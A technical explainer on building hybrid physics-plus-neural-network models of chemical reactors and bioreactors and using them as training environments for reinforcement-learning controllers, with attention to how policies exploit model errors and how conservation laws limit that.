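# Hybrid first-principles and data-driven plant models as training environments for reinforcement learning

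## Why a controller trained on a model learns the model's errors

A hybrid plant model is a computer model of an industrial process that combines physical equations with a component learned from data. The equations are ones engineers trust, such as the balances of mass and energy entering and leaving a vessel. The learned component, usually a neural network, models the parts of the process that nobody can confidently write equations for, such as the speed of a reaction. A hybrid model can be used to train a controller by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error.

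The controller learns by trial and error in a model, then runs the plant, meaning the real process. Every model has errors, and a controller trained on one may depend on those errors. The question here is whether this is less likely with a hybrid model than with a data-driven surrogate, which is a model fitted to data without physical equations. There is little evidence from process plants, so some has to come from buildings and robots.

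### A stirred-tank reactor

One vessel is enough to explain most of the ideas. In a continuous stirred-tank reactor, liquid flows in and out at a steady rate while a stirrer keeps the contents uniform. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, an open-source set of simulated process-control problems, describe a version in which substance A turns irreversibly into substance B and water in a coiled tube provides the cooling. Two equations govern it:

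$$\frac{dC_A}{dt}=\frac{q}{V}(C_{Af}-C_A)-r$$

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{q}{V}(T_f-T)-\frac{\Delta H_R}{\rho C_p}\,r+\frac{UA}{\rho C_p V}(T_c-T)$$

The top equation is a mass balance on A. The amount of A in the volume $V$ changes by what the flow $q$ brings in, minus what it carries out and what reacts. The bottom equation is an energy balance, with terms for the flow, the heat of reaction and the heat transferred between the tank and the coolant. Both contain the reaction rate $r$, which PC-Gym models as $kC_Ae^{-E_A/RT}$. The exponential makes the reactor hard to control. If the reaction gives off heat, a warmer tank reacts faster and warms further, so the tank can become unstable or have more than one steady state.

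The states are the concentration $C_A$ and the temperature $T$. The controlled input is the coolant temperature $T_c$, which can range from 295 to 302 kelvin in PC-Gym's example. Disturbances are changes that the operator does not choose, such as a warmer feed than usual. A real reactor also has operating limits, such as a maximum temperature, and breaching them can damage equipment, spoil the product or injure people.

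### Reinforcement learning, and why it needs a model

In the PC-Gym version, a run lasts 25 minutes and has 60 steps. At each step the controller reads the state and chooses an action, the coolant temperature. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, here a neural network. After each step the controller receives a reward, a number that is lower the further the concentration is from its target. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value of a state is the expected return from following a given policy from that state onwards.

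Training repeatedly runs the policy, measures the returns, and shifts the network's parameters in the direction that raises them. The algorithm needs only a long record of states, actions, rewards and next states, and nothing in that record distinguishes real effects from simulator errors.

A controller needs a very long record of trial and error to learn from. In PC-Gym, each algorithm trained for 50,000 steps. On a real reactor with 25-second steps, that would take two weeks of continuous operation, often with the coolant at settings no operator would choose. On a real extraction column with the one-hour steps PC-Gym uses, it would take 5.7 years. Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, judge that extensive exploration may be impractical or prohibitively expensive where operation is costly, safety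 limits are strict or data are scarce. Most training therefore takes place in simulation, which can run faster than a real plant and puts nobody at risk.

PC-Gym's own results need to be read with some care for this reason. Two of its three algorithms tracked the reactor's targets nearly as well as a benchmark controller with a perfect model of the simulator. But the algorithms were trained and tested on the same simulator, so there was no gap between model and plant for a policy to exploit.

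### From theory to data

*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) treats knowledge-driven and data-driven modelling as opposite strategies, which hybrid models combine. The reactor shows what each kind of model takes from theory and from data.

A first-principles model, such as the two equations above, takes its whole structure from physical theory and uses data only to set a few constants, like $k$ and $E_A$. A data-driven surrogate takes little from theory beyond the choice of variables, and learns from data how the current state and input lead to the next state. One kind of hybrid model takes the two balances from theory and learns the rate $r$ from data, for example with a network that computes it from $C_A$ and $T$. Engineers also call hybrid models grey-box models, though that term can cover almost any mixture of partial theory and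 data.

First-principles models take a lot of labour and a deep understanding of the process, but they may hold outside the conditions covered by the data. Surrogates are quick to build and maintain, but they typically need more data and may fail not far beyond it. Lawrence and colleagues list better extrapolation beyond the fitting data among the "claimed benefits" of hybrid models, but this benefit has yet to be established.

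The survey by Bloor and colleagues distinguishes uncertainty about the parameters of a known equation from structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the equation itself is right. If the reactor has a side reaction that the model omits, no choice of $k$ and $E_A$ will correct the formula for $r$. A hybrid model suits cases where the structural uncertainty is confined to a term or two and the rest of the equations are sound.

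### How exploitation happens

*RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, describes model exploitation, in which a policy optimised in an imperfect model can find transitions that the model misestimates and use them to earn high returns that do not transfer to the true environment. This can happen without anyone intending it, because it follows from two ordinary features of training.

One reason is that training favors policies whose returns the model overstates. A policy's return in the model equals its return in the plant plus the return gap, which is the amount by which the model overstates it. Training raises the total, whether the increase comes from better performance in the plant or from a larger gap. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies would all do equally well in the plant, and the model misjudges each by a random amount that averages zero. The policy with the best score is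 then the one the model overstates most. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, its score is inflated by about 3.2 standard deviations. Real training does not sample policies independently, so the figure is only an illustration, but the bias is in the same direction.

A policy in training can also move outside the states covered by the plant's logs, which form a narrow band because operators tend to hold a plant near a few settings. Suppose the logs of a heat-releasing reactor run from 320 to 335 kelvin and the policy is rewarded for producing B. Within that band, a hotter tank makes more B. A surrogate may extend this trend past 335 kelvin, because the logs contain no counterexample, and miss the point at which the reaction releases heat faster than the coolant can remove it. Training then keeps pushing the policy towards higher temperatures, since every change that warms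 the tank raises the return in the model. In *MOPO*, which presents a method for learning from a fixed dataset, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) warn that models grow less accurate away from their data, that ordinary optimisation may exploit the inaccurate regions, and that a fixed dataset provides no new measurements to correct the mistake.

A model's errors outside its data can be optimistic or pessimistic. The policy moves into regions where the model is too optimistic. It avoids regions where the model is too pessimistic, and the plant loses an opportunity that nobody notices. *Mismatched No More* (2021) describes how an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an accurate model is mistaken, or act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one.

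Exploitation of model errors is a risk, but its size varies. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, using three training seeds and ten test episodes per seed. The differences were small, which the paper attributes to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, so that errors had little time to build up. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task, and a policy trained on long simulated runs lacks this protection.

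### The return gap

An exact formula connects errors in the model to the return gap. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, introduced the telescoping lemma behind it, and Yu and colleagues adapted it to the form that matters here. For a policy $\pi$, with the same rewards and starting states in model and plant:

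$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi)-J_{\text{plant}}(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}_{\text{model}}}\Big[V^{\pi}_{\text{plant}}(s'_{\text{model}})-V^{\pi}_{\text{plant}}(s'_{\text{plant}})\Big]$$

$J$ is the expected return. The average runs over $d^{\pi}_{\text{model}}$, the discounted distribution of states and actions that the policy visits in the model. For each state and action, the formula compares the expected return in the plant, under the same policy, from two next states, the one the model predicts and the one the plant would reach.

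The formula can be derived by comparing runs that follow the model for the first $j$ steps and the plant from then on. When $j$ is zero, the run follows only the plant, and as $j$ grows, it approaches a run on the model alone. Increasing $j$ by one changes a single transition, so it changes the return only by the difference in plant value between the two next states, discounted by $\gamma^{j+1}$. Adding up these changes gives the formula. *MoMA* (2024) states the result for any two transition models and allows infinite sets of states and actions, so it covers a reactor whose temperature varies continuously.

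The factor in front is 9 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. An overstatement too small to notice in one step can therefore be large in the return.

Engineers normally check a model by measuring its average error on held-out test data. A low average does not bound the return gap, because the test data come from whatever policy ran the plant before, while the formula averages over the states that the new policy visits. Suppose a model's temperature prediction is off by 10 kelvin at one test point in a thousand and exact at the rest. Its average error is only 0.01 kelvin, but a policy that holds the tank at that kind of state meets the 10-kelvin error at every step. States missing from the test data contribute nothing to the average, however bad the model's predictions are there.

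The test also measures error in the wrong unit, using kelvins or squared kelvins when the return gap is measured in plant value. An error of half a kelvin hardly matters in the middle of the operating range, but near the point of thermal runaway it may be the difference between normal operation and a shutdown.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a model can fit its validation data well and still control badly. They took a learned model of a cart balancing a pole, whose controller earned a reward of 176, and searched for small changes to the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without worsening the fit. The reward fell to 98 while the fit slightly improved. Because they searched for this model deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such models arise by chance.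 They also surveyed 1,000 ordinary cart-pole models and found that better fit went with higher reward to some degree on data from expert runs, but found no clear trend on data spread over the whole range of states.

Limiting the model's error at every state and action, rather than only on average, does bound how far the model and the plant can disagree about policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives such a bound for rewards between 0 and 1. If the predicted and true probabilities of the next state never differ by more than 0.001 in total variation distance, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the model and the plant can still disagree about which of two policies is better by up to about 10 points of return each way, where the maximum return is 100. The 10-point figure comes from the paper's simplified bound, so the true worst case may be milder. The bound is less useful for process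 models, because many are deterministic and total variation distance treats any two different deterministic predictions as completely different. Yu and colleagues give an alternative that uses the ordinary distance between the two next states, but it requires a limit on how sharply plant value changes between neighbouring states. They call that assumption generally impossible to verify in their setting, and near a runaway the limit would be very large.

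*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a result that applies to every kind of model. It defines a model as exploitable if some pair of policies ranks one way in the model and the opposite way in reality. A gap between predicted and real returns is not enough, because a model that overstated every policy's return by the same amount would still rank the policies correctly. The paper proves that, over any sufficiently rich set of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them exactly as reality does or ranks them all as equal. The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions, and the reversals it guarantees may be tiny, but there is no reason to expect models built on physical equations to be exempt. At best, a hybrid model can make the reversals smaller or limit them to policies that training is unlikely to reach.

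### Impossible predictions and possible but wrong ones

Some model errors break a physical law. A surrogate of the reactor might predict a negative concentration, or more B than the feed could make. An optimiser tends to favour such errors because the impossible extra product raises its score. Lutter, Silberbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Physics Models for Real-world Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem with a robot arm that had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Plans made with a black-box network could drift into states where the string was longer than physically possible, and take shortcuts there. They point out that more data cannot fix this, because the real system never enters those states.

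Other errors break none of the laws in the model. Suppose a hybrid model keeps the mass and energy balances, but its network returns twice the true reaction rate at 345 kelvin. The simulated tank then turns A into B faster than the real one does and releases the matching amount of heat. This prediction is physically possible but wrong. An engineer can catch an impossible prediction by checking a balance, but catching this one takes a measurement from the plant or independent knowledge of the reaction.

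The return-gap formula treats both kinds of error alike, because it depends only on how much better the predicted next state is than the true one. Removing the impossible predictions therefore helps only to the extent that they inflated the return. A policy may gain just as much from a reaction rate that is wrong in a direction that raises the predicted return.

Whether a hybrid model is the better training environment depends on three things. The first is how well it predicts at states and inputs outside its data, where a policy under training is likely to go. The second is whether it leaves fewer or smaller regions for a policy to exploit, and so shrinks the return gap. The third is how much engineering effort it takes, and how much simulation speed and fit to the data it gives up, compared with a surrogate trained on the same plant logs.

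## How a hybrid plant model is built and fitted

Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, published one of the first hybrid models of a process. They modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, a vessel in which cells grow while an operator feeds in nutrient and draws nothing off. In their usual textbook form, the material balances on the cells $X$ and the nutrient $S$ are:

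$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\mu X-\frac{F}{V}X \qquad\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=-\frac{\mu X}{Y}+\frac{F}{V}(S_f-S)$$

$F$ is the feed rate, $V$ the volume, $S_f$ the nutrient concentration in the feed and $Y$ the mass of cells grown per unit of nutrient. The growth rate $\mu$ is hard to model because it depends on how the cells respond to their surroundings and no instrument measures it directly. Psichogios and Ungar used a small neural network to compute the unknown kinetics and fed its output into the balances. Their hybrid interpolated and extrapolated more accurately than a network with no physics in it and needed far fewer training examples, though the data were simulated.

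They also tried two conventional ways to estimate the unknown parameters. An extended Kalman filter corrects a running estimate each time a measurement arrives, and nonlinear programming searches for the values that best fit the measurements. *From Shallow to Deep Bioprocess Hybrid Modeling* (Agharafeie, Ramos and colleagues, 2023), a review of thirty years of hybrid models, reports that both conventional methods performed better than the hybrid when a detailed mechanistic model was available. The hybrid performed better when the mechanistic model was incomplete or unreliable. So an engineer who already has a good rate law should probably just fit its constants.

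The hybrid has another advantage over a filter for training a controller. A filter estimates the current growth rate, while the hybrid's network gives the growth rate at any state, including states the vessel has not yet reached. Psichogios and Ungar point out that the hybrid can therefore make predictions, which a simulator has to do.

### Where the network goes

In a serial hybrid of the stirred-tank reactor, a network $N$ with weights $w$ supplies the reaction rate $r$ in both balances:

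$$\frac{dC_A}{dt}=\frac{q}{V}(C_{Af}-C_A)-N(C_A,T;w)$$

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{q}{V}(T_f-T)-\frac{\Delta H_R}{\rho C_p}N(C_A,T;w)+\frac{UA}{\rho C_pV}(T_c-T)$$

The 1992 bioreactor model has this structure. HILO-MPC's *CSTR Reactor*, a worked example for a control toolbox, sets up a similar model in code. It defines the balances for A, the product B and the temperature, but leaves $r$ unspecified. The same $r$ is subtracted in the balance for A, added in the balance for B and multiplied by the heat of reaction in the temperature balance, so the three stay consistent. A network can also supply a coefficient instead of a rate. For example, if deposits build up on the cooling coil, the network could compute $UA$ from the coolant flow and the time since the last cleaning, while $r$ keeps its textbook formula.

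A parallel hybrid starts from a physical model that already runs by itself, and the network adds a correction to its prediction. With $x$ for the state, $u$ for the coolant temperature and $F_{\text{phys}}$ for the physical model's prediction one step ahead:

$$x_{k+1}=F_{\text{phys}}(x_k,u_k)+N(x_k,u_k;w)$$

Sharma and Liu's *A Hybrid Science-Guided Machine Learning Approach for Modeling Chemical and Polymer Processes* describes how Tian and colleagues modelled batch polymerisation. Their simplified physical model predicted conversion and two average molecular weights inaccurately because it ignored the gel effect, a change in the reaction as the mixture thickens at high conversion. They trained three recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, to predict the errors, and added the predicted errors to the physical model's output. Agharafeie and colleagues advise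 examining the errors first, because a network can't learn from errors that are only noise, and a network alone will do better if the physical model fits worse than a constant would.

In a parallel hybrid, the corrections to $C_A$ and $T$ can be inconsistent with each other, so the corrected predictions can violate balances that the physical model obeys. Putting the correction inside the balances avoids this. In *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*, Thompson and Kramer (1994) used a network to correct the rates from a simple kinetic model of a simulated penicillin fermentation, then used the corrected rates in the material balances. The equivalent corrected rate for the reactor is $r=kC_Ae^{-E_A/RT}+N(C_A,T;w)$.

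The correction can multiply the textbook rate instead:

$$r=kC_Ae^{-E_A/RT}\cdot N(C_A,T;w)$$

When $N$ equals 1, this is the textbook law. When the tank contains no A, the rate is zero regardless of the network's output, whereas an added correction could give a nonzero rate. A known factor also reduces the amount of data needed. Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, give the example of an output that depends on three inputs, where testing every combination of a high and a low value takes eight experiments. If the effect of one input is known from theory and enters as a separate factor, the network has to learn only the effects of the other two, which takes four experiments.

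The saving depends on the factor being correct. If the true reaction rate rises with the square of $C_A$, the network has to correct the formula's error as well as learn what is missing, and it can do so only where it has data. Schweidtmann and colleagues recommend starting with the equations the engineer is certain of, then adding others and checking each time whether the predictions improve.

Physics can also restrict which variables a network receives, without supplying any equations. Agharafeie and colleagues describe modular designs, in which several small networks are connected in the same way as the parts of the process. A version for the reactor might be:

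$$\frac{dC_A}{dt}=N_1(C_A,T,C_{Af};w_1) \qquad\qquad \frac{dT}{dt}=N_2(C_A,T,T_f,T_c;w_2)$$

$N_1$ doesn't take the coolant temperature $T_c$ as an input, so the coolant can change the concentration only by changing the tank's temperature. An ordinary surrogate might learn a direct link between coolant temperature and concentration, for instance because operators usually lowered the coolant temperature when the feed was rich. But this structure doesn't make the heat in $N_2$ match the amount of A that reacts in $N_1$. Schweidtmann and colleagues class such networks as grey-box models, not hybrids.

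### Physics as a penalty

A serial hybrid model has the balances built in as hard constraints, whereas a physics-informed neural network usually has them only as soft constraints, meaning penalties during fitting. This difference matters for model exploitation, but the two approaches are easy to confuse. In *Perspectives on the integration between first-principles and data-driven modeling*, Bradley, Kim and colleagues (2022) call physics-informed machine learning "in many ways a synonym" for hybrid modelling.

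In its standard form, such a network takes time as its input and returns the state, here $\hat C_A(t;w)$ and $\hat T(t;w)$. Fitting minimises the sum of two kinds of error. For the mass balance:

$$L(w)=\sum_i\big(\hat C_A(t_i)-C_{A,i}\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j\Big(\frac{d\hat C_A}{dt}-\frac{q}{V}(C_{Af}-\hat C_A)+r(\hat C_A,\hat T)\Big)^2_{t=t_j}$$

The first sum measures the misfit to the data. The second measures how far the network violates the balance at a chosen set of times $t_j$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A fitted network normally leaves some error in both sums, and the formula doesn't penalize violations between or beyond the chosen times. Agharafeie and colleagues warn that the network may violate the physical laws when it extrapolates. They also note the advantage that the network returns the state directly, so running it doesn't require integrating differential equations.

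The second sum contains $r$, the term the engineer was missing. Schweidtmann and colleagues say that physics-informed networks require a rigorous physical model and serve mainly as fast substitutes for it. The standard form has another drawback for reinforcement learning, because a network that receives only the time describes one run with one schedule of inputs. A policy can choose a new coolant temperature at every step, so the network would also need the current state and input.

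### Fitting a rate that nobody measured

The neural network in a serial hybrid cannot be trained in the usual way, on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, because the plant's instruments record concentrations and temperatures but not $r$, the quantity the network predicts.

Direct fitting works out the missing values first. Rearranging the mass balance gives an estimate of the rate at each sample:

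$$\hat r=\frac{q}{V}(C_{Af}-C_A)-\frac{dC_A}{dt}$$

The engineer estimates the slope $dC_A/dt$ from neighbouring samples and trains the network by ordinary regression on the resulting values of $\hat r$. This is fast, but estimating slopes amplifies measurement noise. Suppose the flow replaces the tank's contents once a minute, the feed contains 1 mole of A per litre, and a fifth of it reacts. The true rate is then 0.2 moles per litre per minute. If the concentration readings have a standard deviation of 0.01 and come every 25 seconds, the slope between two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.034, or 17% of the rate. Sampling twice as often doubles this error. Smoothing the readings reduces it but can also flatten real, fast changes.

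Schweidtmann and colleagues describe a two-step method, published by Vega-Ramon and colleagues in 2021, that avoids taking slopes. First, an optimiser chooses a separate rate for each time step so that the balances reproduce the measured states, with a penalty on large jumps between neighbouring steps. The network then learns to predict these rates from the states. The method needs measurements of every output that changes over time, and Schweidtmann and colleagues caution that it may understate the system's dynamics.

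The alternative is to fit the network through the differential-equation solver, which Psichogios and Ungar did in 1992. The solver runs the whole hybrid from a known starting state, and the optimiser compares the predicted concentrations with the measured ones. It then needs to know how each weight affected each prediction. For weight $w_j$, call this sensitivity $s_j=\partial C_A/\partial w_j$. With the temperature held constant, differentiating the mass balance gives:

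$$\frac{ds_j}{dt}=-\Big(\frac{q}{V}+\frac{\partial N}{\partial C_A}\Big)s_j-\frac{\partial N}{\partial w_j},\qquad s_j(0)=0$$

The last term is the immediate effect of the weight on the rate. The term in brackets carries forward the effect of earlier changes, since a tank that held less A a minute ago still holds less now. The solver computes $s_j$ alongside the concentration. Multiplying each prediction error by the sensitivity at that time and summing the products gives the direction in which to move the weight. *Combining first principles modelling and artificial neural networks* (Oliveira, 2004) derives these equations for a general family of stirred-tank bioreactors.

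Wenzel's teaching notebook, *Hybrid model for CSTR*, works through the method on a reactor in which A and B combine to form X. Each weight needs one sensitivity equation per state. A network with three inputs, ten hidden nodes and one output has 51 weights, so three concentrations require 153 extra equations. Automatic differentiation software applies the chain rule to every arithmetic operation in a program. It can avoid the extra equations by working backwards through the solver's steps, which gives the effect of all the weights in one pass. Wenzel uses it only to compute the derivatives inside the sensitivity equations.

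The notebook's own run uses a smaller network, with 16 weights, and simulated measurements at 30 time points over 100 seconds. Over about 1,000 updates, the sum of squared errors falls from 4.28 to 0.024. This is a typical error of 0.016 kilomoles per cubic metre, compared with starting concentrations of 0.5 for both A and B. The run demonstrates the method well, but it is a weak test of the model because the notebook has no separate test data. All 30 samples also lie on a single path through the possible concentrations, so the fit gives little evidence about the reaction rate away from that path.

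Fitting through the solver suits a model that will later train a policy, because it penalises errors that build up over many steps. The policy's training runs build up errors in the same way, since each step starts from the model's own prediction. However, Schweidtmann and colleagues warn that a model may fit the measured states adequately and completely miscalculate how fast they change. If samples are ten minutes apart, a rate that is too high for five minutes and too low for the next five can give the right concentration at both samples. A policy that acts every 25 seconds would encounter the wrong rates between samples.

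### Fitting in stages or all at once

The physical part of a hybrid usually contains unknown constants too, such as the heat-transfer coefficient. Engineers often fit these first, hold them fixed while they fit the network, and sometimes readjust them at the end. Schweidtmann and colleagues note that fitting in stages can miss the best combination of constants and network. Fitting everything together can find a better one, but a change in the constants can then be offset by a change in the network. In the multiplicative model, for example, doubling $k$ and halving the network's output leaves the predictions unchanged.

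A similar choice is whether to estimate the rates before training the network or to fit the rates and the network's weights together. Bradley and Boukouvala, in *Merging Machine Learning with Mechanistic Models*, compared the two methods on simulated penicillin batches. They fitted serial hybrids to nine 200-hour batches, sampled every three hours, and then tested them on new conditions, including a harder test with higher starting cell concentrations and a richer feed than in any fitting batch. In that test, the model whose rates were estimated first was closer to the true values overall, but it deviated from them in the most nonlinear regions, which they interpreted as overfitting. It also predicted a negative amount of penicillin in the first hours. The model whose rates and weights were fitted together also went below zero, but less so.

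The negative penicillin shows that including material balances, as both models did, does not guarantee physically possible predictions. A balance sums whatever rates it is given, even if a network returns a negative production rate when there is no penicillin to consume.

Oussar and Dreyfus (2001), in *How to Be a Gray Box*, build the hybrid in three stages. They convert the differential equations into fixed-length time steps, train the network to reproduce the imperfect physical model, and finally train it on plant data. The second stage gives the network sensible starting weights. A hybrid with random weights can be unstable when its predictions are fed back as inputs, which makes it hard to train.

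Their example also shows how to decide what the network should learn. A simulated process had two state equations. They trusted the first but doubted the second, which was a constant (8.32) times the first state. The physical model's mean squared error was 0.17, compared with 0.01 from measurement noise alone. Adjusting the constant reduced the error on a test sequence to 0.08. Replacing the linear relationship with a small network reduced it to 0.02, and giving the network the second state as an additional input reduced it to about the noise level. Each change relaxed one assumption, so the drop in error indicated how much error that assumption had caused.

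### Equations that need solving at every step

So far, the next state has followed directly from the current one. Euler's explicit method, the simplest example, takes the rate of change $f$ at the present state and applies it for a whole step of length $h$. The implicit version uses the rate of change at the end of the step:

$$\text{explicit: } x_{k+1}=x_k+h\,f(x_k,u_k) \qquad\quad \text{implicit: } x_{k+1}=x_k+h\,f(x_{k+1},u_{k+1})$$

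The implicit equation is harder to solve because the unknown $x_{k+1}$ is on both sides, but Oussar and Dreyfus recommend the implicit method for its stability. Suppose a temperature disturbance in the tank decays at a rate of 10 per minute and the model takes 25-second steps. The explicit method multiplies the disturbance by $1-10\times 25/60$, or about $-3.2$, at every step, so the simulated temperature swings ever more widely while the real one settles. The explicit method is stable here only for steps shorter than 12 seconds. The implicit method divides the disturbance by about 5.2 at every step and is stable for any step length. Many solvers avoid the instability by taking shorter steps internally. Without such a precaution, a policy could learn to counteract oscillations that the plant doesn't have.

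A program can solve an implicit equation by estimating $x_{k+1}$, putting the estimate into the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeating until the estimate barely changes. Oussar and Dreyfus build a few of these repetitions (three in their example) into the network as extra layers, so that ordinary training methods still work. They consider this practical for models with fewer than about ten states.

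Other physical models are implicit whatever the time step. At steady state, the reactor's mass balance becomes $\frac{q}{V}(C_{Af}-C_A)=N(C_A;w)$, if the temperature is constant. The concentration depends on the rate, and the rate depends on the concentration. Once a solver has found $C_A$, the training algorithm still needs its sensitivity to the weights, and differentiating both sides gives it without going back through the solver's iterations:

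$$\frac{\partial C_A}{\partial w_j}=-\frac{\partial N/\partial w_j}{q/V+\partial N/\partial C_A}$$

*A novel implicit hybrid machine learning model*, from the University of Utah, builds hybrids of this kind in the machine-learning library PyTorch and uses automatic differentiation to solve the implicit equations. On a stirred-tank reactor, the implicit hybrid had a lower modelling error than an explicit one, and both could be trained on noisy data. The researchers then used the implicit model to train a reinforcement-learning policy.

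Implicit models need some care as training environments. A reactor that gives off heat can have several steady states under the same conditions, and the one the solver returns may depend on its first guess. The simulated reactor could then jump between steady states when the policy makes a tiny change to the coolant, whereas a real reactor would take time to move between them.

### From fitted model to training environment

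A reinforcement-learning algorithm usually needs two operations from its environment. Reset starts a new run, and step takes the policy's action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the run has ended. The fitted hybrid model handles the central part of step, predicting how the plant responds to the action, and the engineer has to write the rest.

For the reactor, the reset function sets the starting concentration and temperature, the target, and the feed conditions for each run. If every run starts from the same state, the policy gets little practice at recovering from bad states, but choosing any starting state at random puts the network outside its fitting data from the first step. A reasonable compromise is to draw starting states from the plant's logs, perhaps with small changes.

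The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. *Reinforcement learning for Control*, a tutorial on a stirred-tank reactor, explains that reinforcement learning algorithms generally treat a problem as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A catalyst that loses activity with age breaks this assumption if the state contains only concentration and temperature, because the same readings lead to different outcomes on fresh and old catalyst. Adding the catalyst's age or estimated activity to the state fixes this.

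In each step, the environment first limits the policy's choice to what the equipment can do, such as the coolant range in PC-Gym. It may also limit how much the coolant temperature can change in one step, since a real cooling system can't change temperature instantly. The solver then holds the coolant at that temperature and integrates the hybrid's equations for 25 seconds, calling the network many times. Finally, the environment computes the reward from the new state and checks the operating limits.

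If a run ends when the tank breaches a limit, a policy may learn to breach it on purpose. When the reward is minus the tracking error, for example, a policy that overheats the tank at step 5 of a 60-step run avoids the negative rewards of the other 55 steps. The usual remedy is to penalize the breach by more than the policy could gain by stopping early. Solver failures need the same penalty, because a policy could otherwise learn to cause them. It is also a mistake to correct impossible states silently. Resetting a negative concentration to zero creates material, which violates the balance that the hybrid was built to keep.

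Disturbances should vary as they do at the plant. Feed temperature, for instance, tends to drift over hours, so replaying stretches of the plant's records is more realistic than drawing an independent random value at every step. A hybrid can compute the direct effect of the feed temperature $T_f$ even if $T_f$ hardly varied in the fitting data, because it appears in a known term of the energy balance. A surrogate would have to learn that effect from the data. The hybrid's advantage is partial, because a warmer feed also warms the tank, and the network must then predict a reaction rate at a temperature it may never have been fitted to.

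The environment should add measurement noise only to the policy's observations, and the solver should continue from the noise-free state. If the environment fed the noisy values back into the solver, every reading error would add or remove material and heat in the simulated tank. Leaving out the noise is also risky, because a policy trained on perfect readings may react sharply to small changes that are only instrument error on the real plant.

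## What the physical equations guarantee, and what they leave open

In a serial hybrid, the network's reaction rate enters every balance that the reaction affects. Some totals in the model therefore don't depend on the network at all, however badly it predicts the rate. For a flow reactor with any number of substances and reactions, the material balances are:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=S\,r(c,T)+D(c_{in}-c)$$

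Here $c$ lists the concentrations in the tank, $c_{in}$ the concentrations in the feed, and $r$ the reaction rates, which the network computes. The dilution rate $D$ is the flow divided by the volume. The stoichiometric matrix $S$ has a row for each substance and a column for each reaction, and its entries count the molecules that the reaction makes (positive) or uses up (negative). The water-gas shift, which turns carbon monoxide and water into carbon dioxide and hydrogen, has the column $-1,-1,1,1$ when the substances are listed in that order.

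Now give each substance a fixed weight, collect the weights in $w$ (they have nothing to do with the weights inside a network), and add up the weighted concentrations. The total changes as follows:

$$\frac{d(w^\top c)}{dt}=w^\top S\,r+D\,(w^\top c_{in}-w^\top c)$$

If $w^\top S=0$, the first term on the right is zero and the network drops out. With a constant feed and flow, the total is then:

$$w^\top c(t)=w^\top c_{in}+\big(w^\top c(0)-w^\top c_{in}\big)e^{-Dt}$$

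Atom counts are weights of this kind. The four substances in the water-gas shift contain 1, 0, 1 and 0 carbon atoms, and multiplying these by the column gives $-1+1=0$. The oxygen counts (1, 1, 2, 0) and hydrogen counts (0, 2, 0, 2) also give zero. The model therefore conserves all three elements whatever rate the network returns, even at temperatures far outside its fitting data. The usual solvers also conserve them, apart from rounding, because each step adds multiples of the same rates to all the balances.

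The guarantee depends on how the entries of $S$ are set. *Learning dynamical systems with biochemically informed neural ordinary differential equations* (Fonseca, Laubenbacher and Böttcher, 2026) uses a separate network for each biochemical process and combines the outputs through a matrix like $S$. The engineer can fix the entries of this matrix or fit them. If they are fitted, $w^\top S$ need not be zero.

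An engineer who knows the chemical formulas but not the reactions can still guarantee that the model conserves atoms. In *An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) compute a set of conversions that can be combined to give every conversion in which the atoms balance, and the network supplies a rate for each one in the set. This requires less knowledge than specifying the reactions, but it also rules out less, because the model may use balanced conversions that never happen in the plant.

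Some models are written as a set of balances but don't tie the production of one substance to the consumption of another. Grosfils, Vande Wouwer and Bogaerts (2005), in *Hybrid Neural Network Models of Bioprocesses*, kept the flow terms for a simulated bacterial culture but replaced the whole reaction term $S\,r$ with a network that had one output per substance. In the simulation, growing $10^{11}$ cells took half a gram of nutrient. The hybrid didn't enforce this ratio, so it could predict cell growth without any nutrient being used.

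### A constructed reactor

The following reactor is a constructed example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Substance A turns into B in a stirred tank. The feed contains 2 moles of A per litre and no B, and liquid stays in the tank for 10 minutes on average, so $D$ is 0.1 per minute. The true reaction rate is $kC_A$. At some temperature that the plant's logs don't cover, $k$ is 0.4 per minute. At steady state B leaves as fast as it forms, which gives:

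$$C_B=\frac{2k}{D+k}=\frac{0.8}{0.5}=1.6$$

The other 0.4 moles per litre are unreacted A.

Suppose a policy is rewarded for making B. A data-driven surrogate might predict 2.3 moles of B per litre at a certain temperature, which is more than the feed could produce. Training would then push the policy toward that temperature, even though 0.7 moles per litre of the predicted B could not be made there.

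A hybrid with the two balances built in keeps the sum of A and B at 2 moles per litre. If its network overstates the constant at 1.9 per minute, the hybrid predicts $3.8/2.0=1.9$ moles per litre of product, which is physically possible but 0.3 too high. The prediction stays below 2.0 however large the constant becomes, so it can never exceed the true value of 1.6 by more than 0.4.

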